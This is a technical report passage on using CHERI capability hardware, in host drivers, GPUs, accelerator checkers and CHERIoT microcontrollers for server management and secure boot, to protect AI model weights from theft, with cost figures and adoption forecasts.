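An open replacement for CUDA looks more plausible than it did a few years ago. Stapleton built tools that produce machine code for one NVIDIA chip, the GB10, without using NVIDIA's compiler. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026) describes nvdriver, a kernel module written mainly in Rust with AI-assisted reverse engineering, which runs CUDA and PyTorch. But nvdriver replaces the layer NVIDIA has already opened and still depends on NVIDIA's closed libraries. InsiderLLM's *nvdriver Unlocks What NVIDIA Kept From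 You?* found that its developers had verified it on real hardware only for the V100, a GPU from 2017. For other generations, they had compared their code with NVIDIA's in an emulator. The project's quick progress suggests that AI agents could rebuild the driver library, but it gives less reason to run the result on valuable weights now. NVIDIA's licence also restricts reverse engineering, which would worry a company that depends on NVIDIA for its GPUs.

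A bounded compartment does little to protect against a library that copies weights, because the library's default capability has to cover the buffer holding the weights. It would suit closed libraries that never access the weights, such as one that only reads the GPU's temperature.

The virtual machine is the most practical arrangement for the near future. An ordinary Linux guest would hold the GPU, NVIDIA's driver and the inference engine. A capability-protected system outside it would handle the network and users' requests, and pass only tokens in and out. An attacker would first have to break into the protected system, then find a flaw in a narrow interface. Qubes, a security-focused desktop system, already separates drivers in this way. Linux's virtual-machine support on Morello can so far run only ordinary guests, which is the kind this arrangement needs. The arrangement is less suited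 to large training runs, where the machine with the GPUs must also exchange data with other servers at high speed. The weights would also remain in a conventional system, so a company could get much of the same benefit by putting the request-handling code on a separate server.

### Why NVIDIA might wait

NVIDIA has little commercial reason to act first. No server processor with capabilities is on sale, so a capability version of CUDA would have no customers and only a few Morello boards to run on. The company has supported other processors when there were buyers. It built CUDA for IBM's Power chips while large American supercomputers used them, and stopped in 2024. In July 2025 it said it would bring CUDA to RISC-V, which would be a natural starting point for a CHERI version because the CHERI standard for RISC-V is the most active.

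NVIDIA could probably afford the port itself. It does not publish the size of its closed host code, but if the code is 10 million lines and about 0.3 per cent of them need changes, as in Codasip's Linux port, engineers would have to write or change 30,000 lines. Twenty engineers at $400,000 a year each would cost $8 million a year, a tiny sum for NVIDIA.

Testing and support would cost more over time. NVIDIA would have to test every CUDA release on another kind of processor with each generation of GPU, and support it for years. Hidden bugs would also start causing crashes for customers. But finding those bugs could make an internal test build worthwhile even without a market, as one team in the British defence trial concluded about its own software. NVIDIA could run such a build on Morello boards without promising a product.

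An early sign of change would be NVIDIA accepting patches to its public kernel module repository that give pointers in `ioctl` structures their own type instead of storing them as 64-bit integers. Such patches have almost no use except on capability hardware. The barrier will be gone when NVIDIA ships a pure-capability build of `libcuda` in a regular CUDA release and PyTorch passes its GPU tests with it on a kernel with a recompiled driver.

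## Capability protection inside GPUs and other accelerators

Recompiling the driver and libraries would protect only the host processor's memory accesses. Weights are in GPU memory for most of the time they are in use, and GPU programs read them there through ordinary pointers, without capability checks. Most of these programs use CUDA or other extensions of C++, so they can contain the same memory errors as C++ code on the host.

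### Overflows in GPU programs

Existing GPU memory protection is coarse. In *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) placed two 64-byte buffers 512 bytes apart on an NVIDIA GPU and wrote past the end of the first. A write just past the end landed in unused space, and a write 512 bytes from the start changed the second buffer. Only a write 2 MB away stopped the program. They inferred that the GPU protects memory in 2 MB units, 512 times the size of the host's usual page.

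Such errors occur in ordinary code. *CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 13 buffer overflows in 175 GPU programs from standard benchmark collections. Security researchers have used GPU overflows to corrupt data, redirect programs and run their own code, and one attack made a machine-learning model less accurate. *CAMI* (Lan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness. Each GPU thread is supposed to have private memory, but the hardware can also make that memory available at a second address, which other threads can use. The paper's remedy, tested only in simulation, records each page's owner in the page table.

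Processes on a GPU normally have separate address spaces, so an overflow can reach only the memory of its own process. But in an inference server, that memory includes the weights. To steal them, an attacker would still need a GPU program whose memory accesses depend on input the attacker controls, and a way to get the data out.

GPU errors can also spread to the host. Naylor and colleagues point out that one of NVIDIA's compilers lets GPU code use the memory of the host program that started it. An overflow on the GPU could then change host data, even if capabilities protect that data from the host's own code.

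### How GPU threads can share their bounds

The obvious objection to capabilities on a GPU is that they need longer registers, and a GPU has a great many registers. NVIDIA's GA100 chip has up to 128 cores, each running 64 groups of 32 threads, or 262,144 threads in all. Every thread has its own registers, which already take up much of the chip. Lee and colleagues considered longer registers unacceptable for this reason.

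The Cambridge paper CHERI-SIMT tests the objection by adding capabilities to SIMTight, an open-source GPU design that runs on an FPGA. The prototype has one core with 2,048 threads, each with 32 registers of 32 bits, for a total of 256 KB before compression. SIMTight uses 32-bit addresses, so a capability is 64 bits plus a tag. Each register therefore needs 33 more bits, which increases register storage by 103 per cent.

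Most of the extra bits are copies. Suppose 32 threads run in lockstep and each adds one element of an array to a total. Their pointers hold different addresses but have the same bounds, permissions and tag. Storing those 33 bits once for the group takes 33 bits instead of the 1,056 needed to store them separately for each thread. SIMTight already had circuits that detect when a group's registers hold the same or evenly spaced values and store them in compact form. Its CHERI version keeps the capability bits in a separate compressed store, so they compress well even when the addresses do not.

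When threads in a group take different branches, sometimes only some of them overwrite a register. Often one branch leaves a pointer in the register and the other leaves an ordinary number, whose capability bits are all empty. The hardware then stores one set of capability bits and a mask that shows which threads it applies to. With this addition, only one of the 14 test programs had to store capability bits separately for each thread. In that program, the compiler had merged two branches into a single load, so different threads held pointers to different arrays.

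GPU programs check bounds constantly but rarely set or read them, so the design also saves logic by having the 32 execution lanes share one unit for setting and reading bounds.

| Per core, on the FPGA | Without CHERI | First CHERI version | Optimised CHERI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic blocks | 126,753 | 166,796 (+32%) | 149,356 (+18%) |
| On-chip memory | 2,156 Kbit | 4,399 Kbit (+104%) | 2,394 Kbit (+11%) |
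| Clock speed | 180 MHz | 181 MHz | 180 MHz |

The optimisations cut the extra register storage from 103 to 14 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 7 per cent, but this forecast assumes the compiler will keep capabilities in only half of the registers. None of the test programs used more than half for capabilities.

Programs took 1.6 per cent longer on average, a much smaller slowdown than on Morello, because GPU programs rarely load pointers from memory. The 14 programs include matrix multiplication, sorting and histograms, and none needed changes to its source. The team also translated them into Rust, whose compiler inserts bounds checks in software. The Rust versions took 46 per cent longer than the C++ ones, and bounds checks alone accounted for 34 per cent. The compiler could not remove many of the checks, because a thread's number gives no information about the length of the array it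 indexes.

The tests cover only out-of-bounds accesses. Naylor and colleagues left use after free and compartments on the GPU for later work.

### From one core to a data-centre GPU

CHERI-SIMT shows that capabilities need not double a GPU's register storage, but its percentages may not carry over to an NVIDIA or AMD chip. The largest difference is address length. A GPU with 80 GB of memory needs addresses longer than 32 bits, and the compiled AMD code that Lee and colleagues print keeps each address in a pair of 32-bit registers. A 128-bit capability would take four such registers, or a new kind of register. AMD's chips also have registers that a whole group of threads shares, which might be a natural place to store the bounds.

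The 14 per cent increase in storage is measured against SIMTight's ordinary registers, which are already compressed to 45 per cent of their full size. The same extra storage would be only about 6 per cent of an uncompressed register file, but a chip without SIMTight's compression circuits would have to add them.

The prototype has one core and no data caches on the GPU side. A commercial GPU would have to carry tags through two levels of cache that many cores share. The team expects this to add little overhead, since capabilities hardly changed the memory traffic, but nobody has measured it. The prototype runs at 180 MHz, which leaves more time in each cycle for a bounds check than a commercial GPU has at 1 GHz or more. None of the 14 programs is a language model.

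The logic that capabilities add would be a smaller share of a commercial core than of SIMTight, because a commercial core has many more features. The same happened with CPUs, where Morello's increase in area was much smaller than that of the academic prototypes.

### CapChecker, which leaves the accelerator alone

Redesigning every accelerator would take years, so some of the same researchers tried putting the capability check outside the accelerator. *Adaptive CHERI Compartmentalization for Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Cheng, Markettos and colleagues, 2025) describes CapChecker, a block of hardware between an accelerator and main memory. CapChecker holds a table of capabilities that the accelerator cannot read or change.

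Suppose a program wants an accelerator to multiply matrix A by matrix B and write the result to C:

1. The driver on the CPU allocates three buffers and sends a capability for each to CapChecker over a separate connection. CapChecker checks the tag of each capability and stores it with a task number and a buffer number.
2. The driver writes the buffers' starting addresses to the accelerator's control registers and starts the task.
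3. The accelerator asks to read an address in A. The request comes from the port that serves A, so CapChecker knows the task and the buffer.
4. CapChecker looks up the capability, works out its bounds, and checks the address and the permission to read.
5. If the request is legal, it goes on to memory. If not, CapChecker blocks it, marks the table entry and sets a flag for the CPU.
6. When the task ends, the driver removes the three capabilities and clears the control registers. After an illegal request it also erases the buffers.

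Step 3 is the weak point. If an accelerator sends all its requests through one port, a read that runs off the end of A looks the same as a legitimate read of B. Cheng and colleagues distinguish the two by putting the buffer's number in the top eight bits of the address. An accelerator that calculates addresses from untrusted data could alter those bits, so in the worst case CapChecker separates tasks but not the buffers within a task.

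The team tested 19 small accelerators alongside a CHERI processor, timing the programs in a hardware simulation and measuring circuit area with an FPGA maker's design tools. The check added 1.4 per cent to the run time on average and under 5 per cent for most programs. One very short task took 30 per cent longer, at 5,020 clock cycles instead of 3,863. A 256-entry table added about 15 per cent to the circuit area. The percentage would be smaller for a large accelerator, because the table's size depends on the number of buffers, not the amount of arithmetic. Certain inputs caused errors such as buffer overflows in most of the accelerators, for instance when a user set a loop to run past the end of an array.

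CapChecker's design excludes GPUs and Google's TPUs because they manage memory themselves while they run. *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization* (Cheng, 2026) still listed support for them as future work in April. CapChecker also trusts the driver, which is a large assumption on a GPU host, and it cannot check accesses that stay inside the accelerator. A data-centre GPU keeps model weights in its own memory, so a checker on the path to host memory would miss nearly every access to them. CapChecker would be more useful for network cards, or for simpler AI chips that leave memory management to the CPU.

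### Compared with the IOMMU

Servers already have an IOMMU, a unit that checks devices' accesses to host memory. The table compares it with CapChecker, using one GPU's 217 GB share of DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the large buffer.

| | IOMMU | CapChecker |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest unit of protection | A page, usually 4 KB | One byte, for small buffers |
| Entries for a 217 GB buffer | 53 million with 4 KB pages, 103,000 with 2 MB pages | 1 |
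| Two buffers in one page | Cannot separate them | Separates them if it knows which buffer each request is for |
| Address translation | Yes | No |
| State of development | In ordinary servers | FPGA prototype |

CapChecker protects small buffers better than an IOMMU does and needs fewer entries for large ones. But a server would probably keep the IOMMU for address translation, so CapChecker would supplement it. Neither would stop the attack described earlier, in which a compromised GPU fed bad data to its own driver.

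### Cheaper checks made for GPUs

GPU researchers have designed lighter schemes that keep pointers at 64 bits. In GPUShield, by Lee and colleagues, the driver assigns each buffer a random number and stores it, encrypted, in the unused top bits of the pointer. On each access, the core uses the number to look up the buffer's bounds in a table. This works because GPU programs use few buffers, an average of 6.5 across 145 benchmarks, so a tiny cache holds nearly all the bounds a core needs.

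The other two schemes come from NVIDIA researchers. cuCatch is a debugging tool whose compiler inserts the checks in software. *GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2026) moves the same checks into hardware, with new instructions and a small cache of bounds in each core. The paper also describes a version that needs no recompilation, which would suit closed-source libraries. This version uses a 7-bit tag in the pointer, much like memory tagging on CPUs.

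| Scheme | What it checks | Hardware change | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUShield | Bounds of the buffers passed to a GPU program; not use after free | About 0.9 KB of bounds cache in each core | 0.8%, simulated |
| cuCatch | Bounds where the compiler can trace the pointer, tags elsewhere; use after free | None | 36%, simulated, and 12.5% more memory |
| GPUArmor | As cuCatch | New instructions and a bounds cache | 8%, simulated |
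| GPUArmor without recompiling | Tags only | The bounds cache | 2.2%, simulated |
| CHERI-SIMT | Bounds and permissions of every pointer, and forged pointers; not yet use after free | Longer registers, tags in memory, new instructions | 1.6%, on an FPGA |
| CapChecker | Requests to main memory, by buffer or by task | A separate block outside the accelerator | 1.4%, simulated |

The slowdowns in the last column come from different programs and machines, so their order means little. GPUArmor's figures are probably the best guide to a data-centre GPU, because they were measured on a simulated GA100 running 28 real workloads. Most of its 8 per cent slowdown came from the new instructions disrupting the compiler's other optimisations. GPUArmor estimates that a better compiler would reduce the slowdown to 2.3 per cent.

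cuCatch's use of memory rules it out in production. An eighth of a 217 GB share is 27 GB, on a device where memory is scarce. GPUArmor needs only 32 bytes or so for each buffer, however large.

Capabilities add protection against forged pointers. Naylor and colleagues note that GPUShield lets some pointers skip the check for speed, and argue that an attacker who can alter a pointer could mark it as one of these. Lee and colleagues say that the buffer numbers are encrypted and a wrong guess stops the program, but that doesn't address pointers that skip the check. Ibn Ziad and colleagues add that GPUShield can track only 128 buffers on systems with 57-bit addresses, and three of their 28 workloads had more than a thousand. When GPUArmor relies on tags, it misses about 1 in 126 accesses to the wrong buffer. It also assumes that the attacker can supply data to a GPU program but cannot run their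 own.

### Tags between chips

A capability is valid only while its tag stays with it. In both Cambridge prototypes, the CPU and the accelerator are on one FPGA and share main memory, so a CHERI-SIMT program can receive a capability directly from the CPU. In a GPU server, the CPU and GPU are usually separate chips with separate memories.

PCI Express, the usual link between host and GPU, has no place for a CHERI tag, so a capability sent across it arrives as 16 bytes of ordinary data. A GPU that supports capabilities would therefore have to make its own. The host would send an address and a length as plain numbers, and trusted firmware on the GPU would derive a capability from the GPU's root capability. If the host sent the wrong length, the GPU would enforce the wrong bounds.

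The receiving side also has to clear the tag of any capability that incoming data overwrites, as Morello does when its GPU writes to memory and CapChecker does on every write. The same rule would have to apply to NVLink, NVIDIA's link between GPUs, and to RDMA.

Engineers could design a link that carries a one-bit tag for every 16 bytes, but the receiver would have to trust the sender. A compromised GPU could then send the host forged capabilities with valid tags. An address from one machine also means little on another. Clearing tags at each boundary is probably the right permanent rule, and it does not affect model weights. Software that needs to send a linked structure can send offsets and rebuild the pointers on arrival.

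At one bit for every 16 bytes, the tags for an H100's 80 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the GPU, would take up 625 MB. They should add little memory traffic, because weights fill most of the memory and a controller can record compactly that a large region holds no capabilities. The tags could also be stored in spare error-correction bits, as on some CPUs, if the GPU has any to spare.

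### Does matrix arithmetic need per-object checks?

Capability protection inside the GPU is mostly unnecessary for the weights themselves. Suppose a GPU program multiplies a batch of numbers by a 4 GB weight matrix and reads past the end. If the next buffer holds more weights, the program has read data it was already allowed to read. If the operator leaves an unmapped 2 MB page after the matrix, the GPU's existing protection stops a simple overrun. Giving a 217 GB buffer its own 2 MB pages wastes at most 2 MB, or 0.001 per cent.

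Compilers can also prove much of this code safe in advance. Lee and colleagues found that compile-time analysis made all runtime checks unnecessary for some programs with simple addressing. It failed on graph programs, which look up one address to find the next. In a language model, the riskiest step is probably the first, where the GPU uses each token's number as an index into a table. A company can check that number once on the host, or add a software check to that one GPU program. The checks in Futhark, a GPU language that checks only the operations that need it, slow programs by 6 per cent on average.

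GPU programs can have many small buffers as well as a few large ones. The matrix-multiplication benchmark that Ibn Ziad and colleagues tested had 149 separate allocations, and a machine-learning benchmark called ncf had more than 3,000. In a real inference server, the small buffers might hold users' conversations or the addresses of functions. An overflow that overwrites a function's address could give an attacker control of a program that can read every weight. Per-object checks help protect thousands of small buffers, where page-level gaps do little.

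The value of capabilities on the GPU also depends on who writes the GPU code. An inference service runs a fixed set of programs that the company can test and analyse, while a research cluster runs new ones every day, some of them written by AI agents. Even on a research cluster, capabilities would not stop a program that has permission to read the weights from copying them out, because doing so requires no memory error. They would help most where code that should not see the weights shares a process with code that needs to read them.

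### What a GPU vendor would have to show

A slowdown on the GPU reduces throughput more than the same slowdown on the host, because the GPU does most of the computation and is rarely idle. In a training cluster of 504 GPUs, an 8 per cent longer step is like losing about 37 of them, and a 1.6 per cent longer step is like losing about eight. A vendor would therefore need results from a full-scale design with 64-bit addresses, shared caches and many cores. The results should cover one large training job and one busy inference service, and report power and chip area as well as speed.

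The vendor would also have to test the protection by attacking it. It could start with the known overflows in public GPU programs, then add errors in stack memory, freed buffers and memory shared between threads. The maths libraries must run with the checks on, because the GPU spends most of its time running them. The tests should also overwrite stored capabilities from the host, a network card and a second GPU, and check that each write clears the tags.

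NVIDIA's researchers already have a design that needs no recompilation and slows programs by about 2 per cent in simulation, and this would be the hardest alternative to improve on. To justify capabilities, NVIDIA would have to find errors in real AI workloads that CHERI stops and this design misses, and show that an attacker could use them to reach the weights.

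## Capability microcontrollers for server management and secure boot

A GPU host contains several processors besides its main CPU. Some are simple enough that a capability version could replace them without changes to Linux, CUDA or the GPU. CHERIoT, the version of CHERI for 32-bit microcontrollers, already exists as a chip, so capabilities could reach AI servers through these small controllers before anyone sells a CHERI server processor.

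### What the small controllers can do to the host

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server's main board, with its own processor, memory and network connection. It runs whenever the server has power, even with the host switched off. Administrators use it to restart a machine that has stopped responding, view its screen remotely and install new firmware. An attacker who takes over the BMC can do the same, so he could write altered firmware to the flash chip the host boots from and then restart the host. That firmware runs before Linux, so it can load a kernel that copies the weights out of the page cache, and nothing inside Linux can reliably detect it.

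The usual defence is a root of trust, which starts before the host, checks the signature on the host's firmware, and keeps the host off if the check fails. It also signs a report of which firmware is running, using a private key that never leaves the chip. A company's key server can check this report, a step called attestation, before it releases the key that decrypts the weights. An attacker who controls the root of trust can sign a report describing clean firmware while the host runs the attacker's firmware, and the key server will send him the key.

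BMC flaws include memory errors and logic errors. CVE-2024-36435, in the firmware of many Supermicro servers, was a stack buffer overflow that someone could trigger over the network without a password. CVE-2024-54085, in AMI's MegaRAC, BMC software that several server makers use, was a logic error that let an outsider skip the login check. In June 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA added the AMI flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. Capabilities would have turned the Supermicro overflow into a crash but would not have prevented the AMI flaw.

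Small controllers have fewer defences than the host, which strengthens the case for hardware checks on them. Microsoft's *First steps in CHERIoT Security Research* (2023) describes embedded firmware as mostly written in C, usually with no protection against memory errors and little isolation between its parts.

### How CHERIoT differs from CHERI on a server

CHERIoT grew out of work by Microsoft's Cambridge research lab, its security response team and the group that designs chips for its Azure cloud service, according to Microsoft's *What's the smallest variety of CHERI?* (2022). A poster from the CHERIoT Platform (2023), the open-source project that maintains the design, shows how CHERIoT's capabilities fit in 64 bits.

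| | CHERI for servers (RISC-V draft) | CHERIoT |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a capability | 128 bits | 64 bits |
| Address | 64 bits | 32 bits |
| Permissions | 12 bits | 6 bits, compressed |
| Bounds exact to the byte | Below 4,096 bytes | Up to 511 bytes |
| Page tables | Yes | No |
| Ordinary pointers beside capabilities | Optional | No |
| When a stale heap pointer fails | After the next sweep, on CheriBSD | When the program next loads it from memory |

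The last row shows CHERIoT's main advantage. Suppose the firmware frees a 4,096-byte buffer that held a software update, but a copy of the pointer remains in a global variable. The allocator sets one bit in a bitmap for every 8 bytes of the buffer, or 512 bits. Whenever the program loads a capability from memory, a circuit called the load filter looks up the bit for the capability's base. If the bit is set, the filter clears the capability's tag, which makes the stale pointer unusable. The filter does not check copies already in registers, so the allocator must make sure that none remain when it returns. The processor saves other threads' registers to memory when it switches threads, so the filter checks those copies when they are reloaded.

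The allocator still cannot reuse the buffer, because clearing its bits would make the old pointers work again. A second circuit, the background revoker, solves this by clearing the tag of every capability that points to freed memory. It scans memory in the cycles when the program is not loading or storing. Scanning 256 KiB takes 32,768 reads of 8 bytes. At 250 MHz and one read per cycle, the scan takes at least 0.13 milliseconds, or twice as long on a narrow memory bus.

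Microcontroller firmware usually runs as one program with access to everything. CHERIoT's operating system divides it into compartments, and a small trusted routine, the switcher, handles calls between them. The switcher clears the registers and blocks access to the caller's part of the stack, so the called compartment receives only what the caller passes to it. In the Microsoft technical report *CHERIoT*, Amar, Chen and colleagues (2023) aim for many compartments even on devices with less than 256 KiB of memory.

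Compartments can also divide up access to hardware. A post on the CHERIoT Platform (2026) site describes a timer whose registers the scheduler can read and write, while other compartments can only read the 64-bit field that holds the time. On a root of trust, the code that parses incoming messages could likewise read a status register without having access to the key store beside it.

### Auditing what each compartment can reach

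The linker, the tool that joins the compiled pieces of a program, writes a report on every CHERIoT firmware image. For each compartment, the report lists the functions it offers, the functions it can call in other compartments, and the hardware registers it can reach. The list is complete because developers fix the set of compartments when they build the image. CheriBSD programs, by contrast, can load libraries while they run, and Guzairov and colleagues used this to reach a private key.

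An AI company could check the report against rules, for example that only the signature-checking compartment can reach the key registers and only the update compartment can write to flash. If a supplier's new version of the network code gained access to the keys, the build would fail the check before anyone installed it. The paper *CHERIoT RTOS* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents auditing as a defence against supply-chain attacks, and lowRISC's *Sonata v1.0 release* includes an exercise in which developers use the auditing tool to prove properties of their own compartments.

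The report shows which paths exist but not how the code uses them. A compartment that legitimately holds the signing key could still sign a false attestation if its logic were wrong, and the AMI flaw came from this kind of mistake.

### Cost in area and speed

CHERIoT adds 1 per cent to the area of a security chip built around Ibex, a tiny open-source RISC-V core. A chip maker would otherwise use physical memory protection, the standard RISC-V method, which sets access rules for a limited number of memory regions and gives much weaker protection. *Area Comparison of CHERIoT and PMP in Ibex* (2025) reports that physical memory protection with 16 regions makes the core 42 per cent larger and the whole chip about 0.6 per cent larger. The extra area needed for capabilities is therefore about 0.4 per cent of the chip.

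The slowdown is larger. In *CHERIoT*, the conference paper that followed the technical report, adding capabilities to the first Ibex prototype lowered its score on CoreMark, a standard test for small processors, by about 13 per cent, or 21 per cent with the load filter as well. Some of the slowdown occurs because a core with a 33-bit memory bus needs two transfers to load a capability. A 65-bit bus needs only one but takes more area. The slowdown should hardly matter for secure boot, because separate circuits usually do the heavy cryptography and the core mainly gives them instructions.

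### What has been proved about the core

Formal verification has gone further for CHERIoT-Ibex than for Morello, where the proof covered the instruction set but not the circuits. Microsoft's answers in CHERI Alliance's *CHERIoT* (2026), the certificate for version 1.0 of the core, describe two proofs about the circuit design. A group at Oxford proved that the core behaves as the formal specification requires. Researchers at the German university RPTU then used the tool VeriCHERI to look for any way, including through timing, that data could cross a boundary when capabilities forbid it. They found none with the core's caches off. With caches on, timing could leak data to code that should not see it, but that code still could not change anything.

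A root of trust holds secrets for years, so its designer should probably leave the caches off or keep the keys in separate hardware that the core cannot read.

The certificate also lists conditions that the rest of the chip must meet. An external debugger can put the core in a mode that skips capability checks and gives access to all memory. Microsoft expects manufacturers to disable this permanently in production chips, but a buyer would have to confirm that they did. Other devices on the chip must not be able to write tags, or a faulty one could forge capabilities. The certificate covers only the design of the core, so each finished chip needs its own review.

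### From research core to product

The CHERIoT instruction set is settled. CHERIoT Platform's *CHERIoT 1.0 Released!* (2025) announced the specification in November 2025 and noted that the developers had not changed the instruction set since December 2024.

Chips have come more slowly. In 2023 SCI Semiconductor, which Chisnall co-founded, hoped to have its first CHERIoT silicon in 2024. By April 2025, *Project Sunburst* (Ferris and Povey, 2025), a set of slides from the heads of lowRISC and SCI, gave late 2025 as the date for the first chips and early 2026 for high volume. The first batch arrived around March 2026. CHERIoT Platform's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) describes the chip as the first silicon version of CHERIoT, with a core that runs at up to 250 MHz, below the 300 MHz maximum given in the slides.

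In September, *Start-up behind ultra-secure microchip raises £5m* (Rahman, 2026) reported that SCI had raised £5 million to increase production. The company had orders worth over £2 million and government contracts worth £7.7 million, so most of the demand so far has been publicly funded. Rahman calls the ICENI range the first chips based on CHERI, although Morello came earlier. In November, *SCI Semiconductor* (Hackett, 2026) still described the company as "developing" the devices. The company's brochure (SCI Semiconductor, 2026) lists critical infrastructure, industrial automation, aerospace, medical devices and vehicles as intended uses, but not servers.

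Capability microcontrollers are more likely to reach data centres through Microsoft, because it designs security chips for its own servers. Microsoft says that every new Azure server contains its hardware security module, a tamper-resistant chip that protects keys. It has also funded CHERIoT. In June 2024, Microsoft and lowRISC began bringing CHERIoT-Ibex to the quality commercial products need (lowRISC 2024), and in March 2026 the core passed the CHERI Alliance's certification.

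It is harder to establish that an Azure server contains a capability microcontroller. In 2023 Microsoft was only "considering" the core for its products. When SCI Semiconductor announced its chips, it quoted Microsoft's David Weston welcoming the use of the core in "an upcoming silicon product", but that product was SCI's. The certificate covers a design that anyone can download and names no machine that uses it. These statements show that Microsoft thinks the core is good enough to build, but they are not evidence that it protects any server.

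### What a microcontroller can replace

Many BMCs run OpenBMC, a Linux system for management controllers, on chips much larger than ICENI. Aspeed's commonly used AST2600, for example, has two Arm Cortex-A7 cores and supports far more memory than a microcontroller does. Because CHERIoT has no page tables or multicore support and OpenBMC depends on ordinary Linux processes, OpenBMC could not be recompiled for CHERIoT the way Codasip recompiled Linux for the X730.

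| Job on the server | Usual hardware | Could a CHERIoT chip do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking firmware at start-up | Root of trust | Yes |
| Attestation and key storage | Root of trust | Yes, with separate circuits for the cryptography |
| Power sequencing, fans and sensors | Microcontroller or programmable logic | Yes, where a microcontroller does it now |
| Remote screen, web interface and virtual disks | BMC running Linux | No, unless somebody writes a much smaller replacement |
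| Firmware in disks and network cards | The manufacturer's own controllers | Only if the manufacturer adopts it |

Both BMC flaws described earlier were in code that serves remote requests, which a microcontroller cannot take over. A root of trust running on CHERIoT would limit the damage by blocking altered host firmware at the next restart, but it would not stop an attacker from using the BMC to switch off hundreds of machines during a training run.

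For the BMC itself, an AI company could run OpenBMC on a 64-bit capability core that supports Linux, such as the X730. The BMC may be the easiest place in a server to use Codasip's Linux port, because a BMC needs neither CUDA nor a data-centre GPU driver, and its software is mostly open source. A company with thousands of identical hosts could instead drop most of the BMC's functions and run only a small program that accepts signed commands to restart a machine or install approved firmware. CHERIoT already has a network stack that such a program could use.

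Kelly's (2025) slides on Microsoft's server security include the Datacenter Secure Control Module, which holds the management controller and the platform's root of trust. Modules of this type are separate cards, so a server maker could replace the controller and root of trust by changing the card, while keeping the main board, processors and GPUs.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

Two open-source designs, OpenTitan and Caliptra, are the obvious places to put a CHERIoT core. OpenTitan, which lowRISC manages, began as a separate security chip that sits on a circuit board and checks other components' firmware. Caliptra is a smaller block that chip makers build into a processor or accelerator. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed its specification. According to Microsoft, Caliptra verifies the firmware loaded into the chip and signs measurements of that firmware with its own identity.

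| | OpenTitan | Caliptra |
|---|---|---|
| Where it sits | On the board, usually as its own chip | Inside a CPU, GPU or other large chip |
| Processor core | Ibex | VeeR EL2, a different RISC-V core |
| Main language of the firmware | C, with some Rust | Rust |
| Work needed for CHERIoT | Swap in CHERIoT-Ibex and recompile | Change the core or add capabilities to it |

OpenTitan is a much better fit. CHERIoT-Ibex is a modified version of the core that OpenTitan already uses, and SCI built ICENI with OpenTitan's hardware blocks, so engineers have already done part of the work. OpenTitan would also benefit more because more of its firmware is written in C.

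Caliptra would gain less from CHERIoT because its firmware is in Rust. CHERIoT would still check the firmware's unsafe blocks and add compartments, but a chip maker would have to adopt a different core. Caliptra's position inside the chip matters more for protecting weights than these additions would. A GPU with its own root of trust can prove its identity to a key server without relying on anything on the board. This is close to what the draft SL5 standard requires of an accelerator, and it works without capabilities.

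### How much weight theft this would prevent

Capability microcontrollers such as CHERIoT would do very little to protect a host that handles unencrypted weights. A memory error in the kernel, the GPU driver or the inference server would still expose the weights. Nobody has published the share of serious attacks that go through the small controllers, but generous guesses give an idea of the scale. Suppose a tenth of software attacks on a host use its management or boot chips, capability microcontrollers could run half of that code, and 70 per cent of the flaws there are memory errors. CHERIoT would then stop about 3.5 per cent of the attacks (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.7).

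Altered firmware can survive a reinstallation of Linux and stay hidden for years, so an SL5 attacker would value it more than a single break-in. A sound root of trust removes that option, so the attacker must break into the host again after every restart.

Microcontrollers would matter far more in the draft SL5 standard's design, where one could enforce the limit on outgoing data. At 1 Mbit/s, a 250 MHz microcontroller has 250 cycles per bit, or 8,000 per 32-bit word, which is plenty of time to count and forward the traffic. A CHERIoT chip could isolate the packet parser in a compartment with no access to the registers that set the rate. An overflow in the parser would then make the device fail safely, by crashing and cutting the connection.

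The program might also be short enough to prove correct. Anthropic's proofs cover single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, which could include a rate limiter. A proof would make the capability checks less necessary, and it would also address logic errors that they can't catch, such as a counter that resets too early.

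## When capability hardware could reach GPU servers

The usual guess is that GPU servers with capability hosts are about a decade away. This could refer to first production use, when an AI company keeps valuable weights on GPU servers whose processor, kernel and GPU driver all use capabilities, or to majority use, when most of the company's GPU servers work this way. Majority use might come several years after first production use.

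### How earlier forecasts turned out

Published forecasts for CHERI mostly cover small chips and the RISC-V standard, and extend only a year or two ahead. They can't directly test a ten-year estimate, but they show how well the people closest to CHERI predict their own progress.

| Forecast | Made in | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCI Semiconductor ships CHERIoT chips | Spring 2024 | Late 2024 | First chips arrived around March 2026 |
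| First commercial CHERI products ship | Spring 2024 | Within 18 months | Missed by a few months |
| Embedded devices adopt CHERI before phones | May 2024 | Next few years | Right so far |
| RISC-V ratifies its CHERI standard | December 2024 | 28 August 2025 | Missed |
| SCI starts mass production | November 2025 | 2026 | A trade report in November 2026 still called the chips "developing" |
| RISC-V ratifies its CHERI standard | April 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 | No vote to freeze the text by mid-August |

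The first two forecasts come from Watson and colleagues, who also hoped to see commercial chips in use in 2024 or 2025. The 18-month forecast looks more accurate if a licensable processor design counts as a product, because Codasip already had one. The mass-production forecast comes from CHERIoT (2025), which reported that SCI's first chips were on their way back from the factory.

SCI's chips took about 23 months instead of eight. RISC-V planned to ratify the standard less than nine months after approving its plan, but more than 20 months later it had not held the vote that comes before ratification. So CHERI work forecast to take months has tended to take two or three times as long. That factor is probably too large for long forecasts, since problems that can badly delay a small team's eight-month project would make little difference over eight years.

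The only forecast that has held up is also the least encouraging for GPU hosts. DSIT's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* (2024), a study for the British government, predicted that CHERI would probably reach embedded devices first because their processors are simpler and cheaper to design. It rated adoption in phones as unlikely in the near term. Its other case studies covered telecoms equipment, cars and defence, and none covered data centres.

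### The RISC-V "Y" base

Each RISC-V chip implements one of several base instruction sets and adds optional extensions. The CHERI version will be a new base, now called Y, with registers wide enough to hold capabilities.

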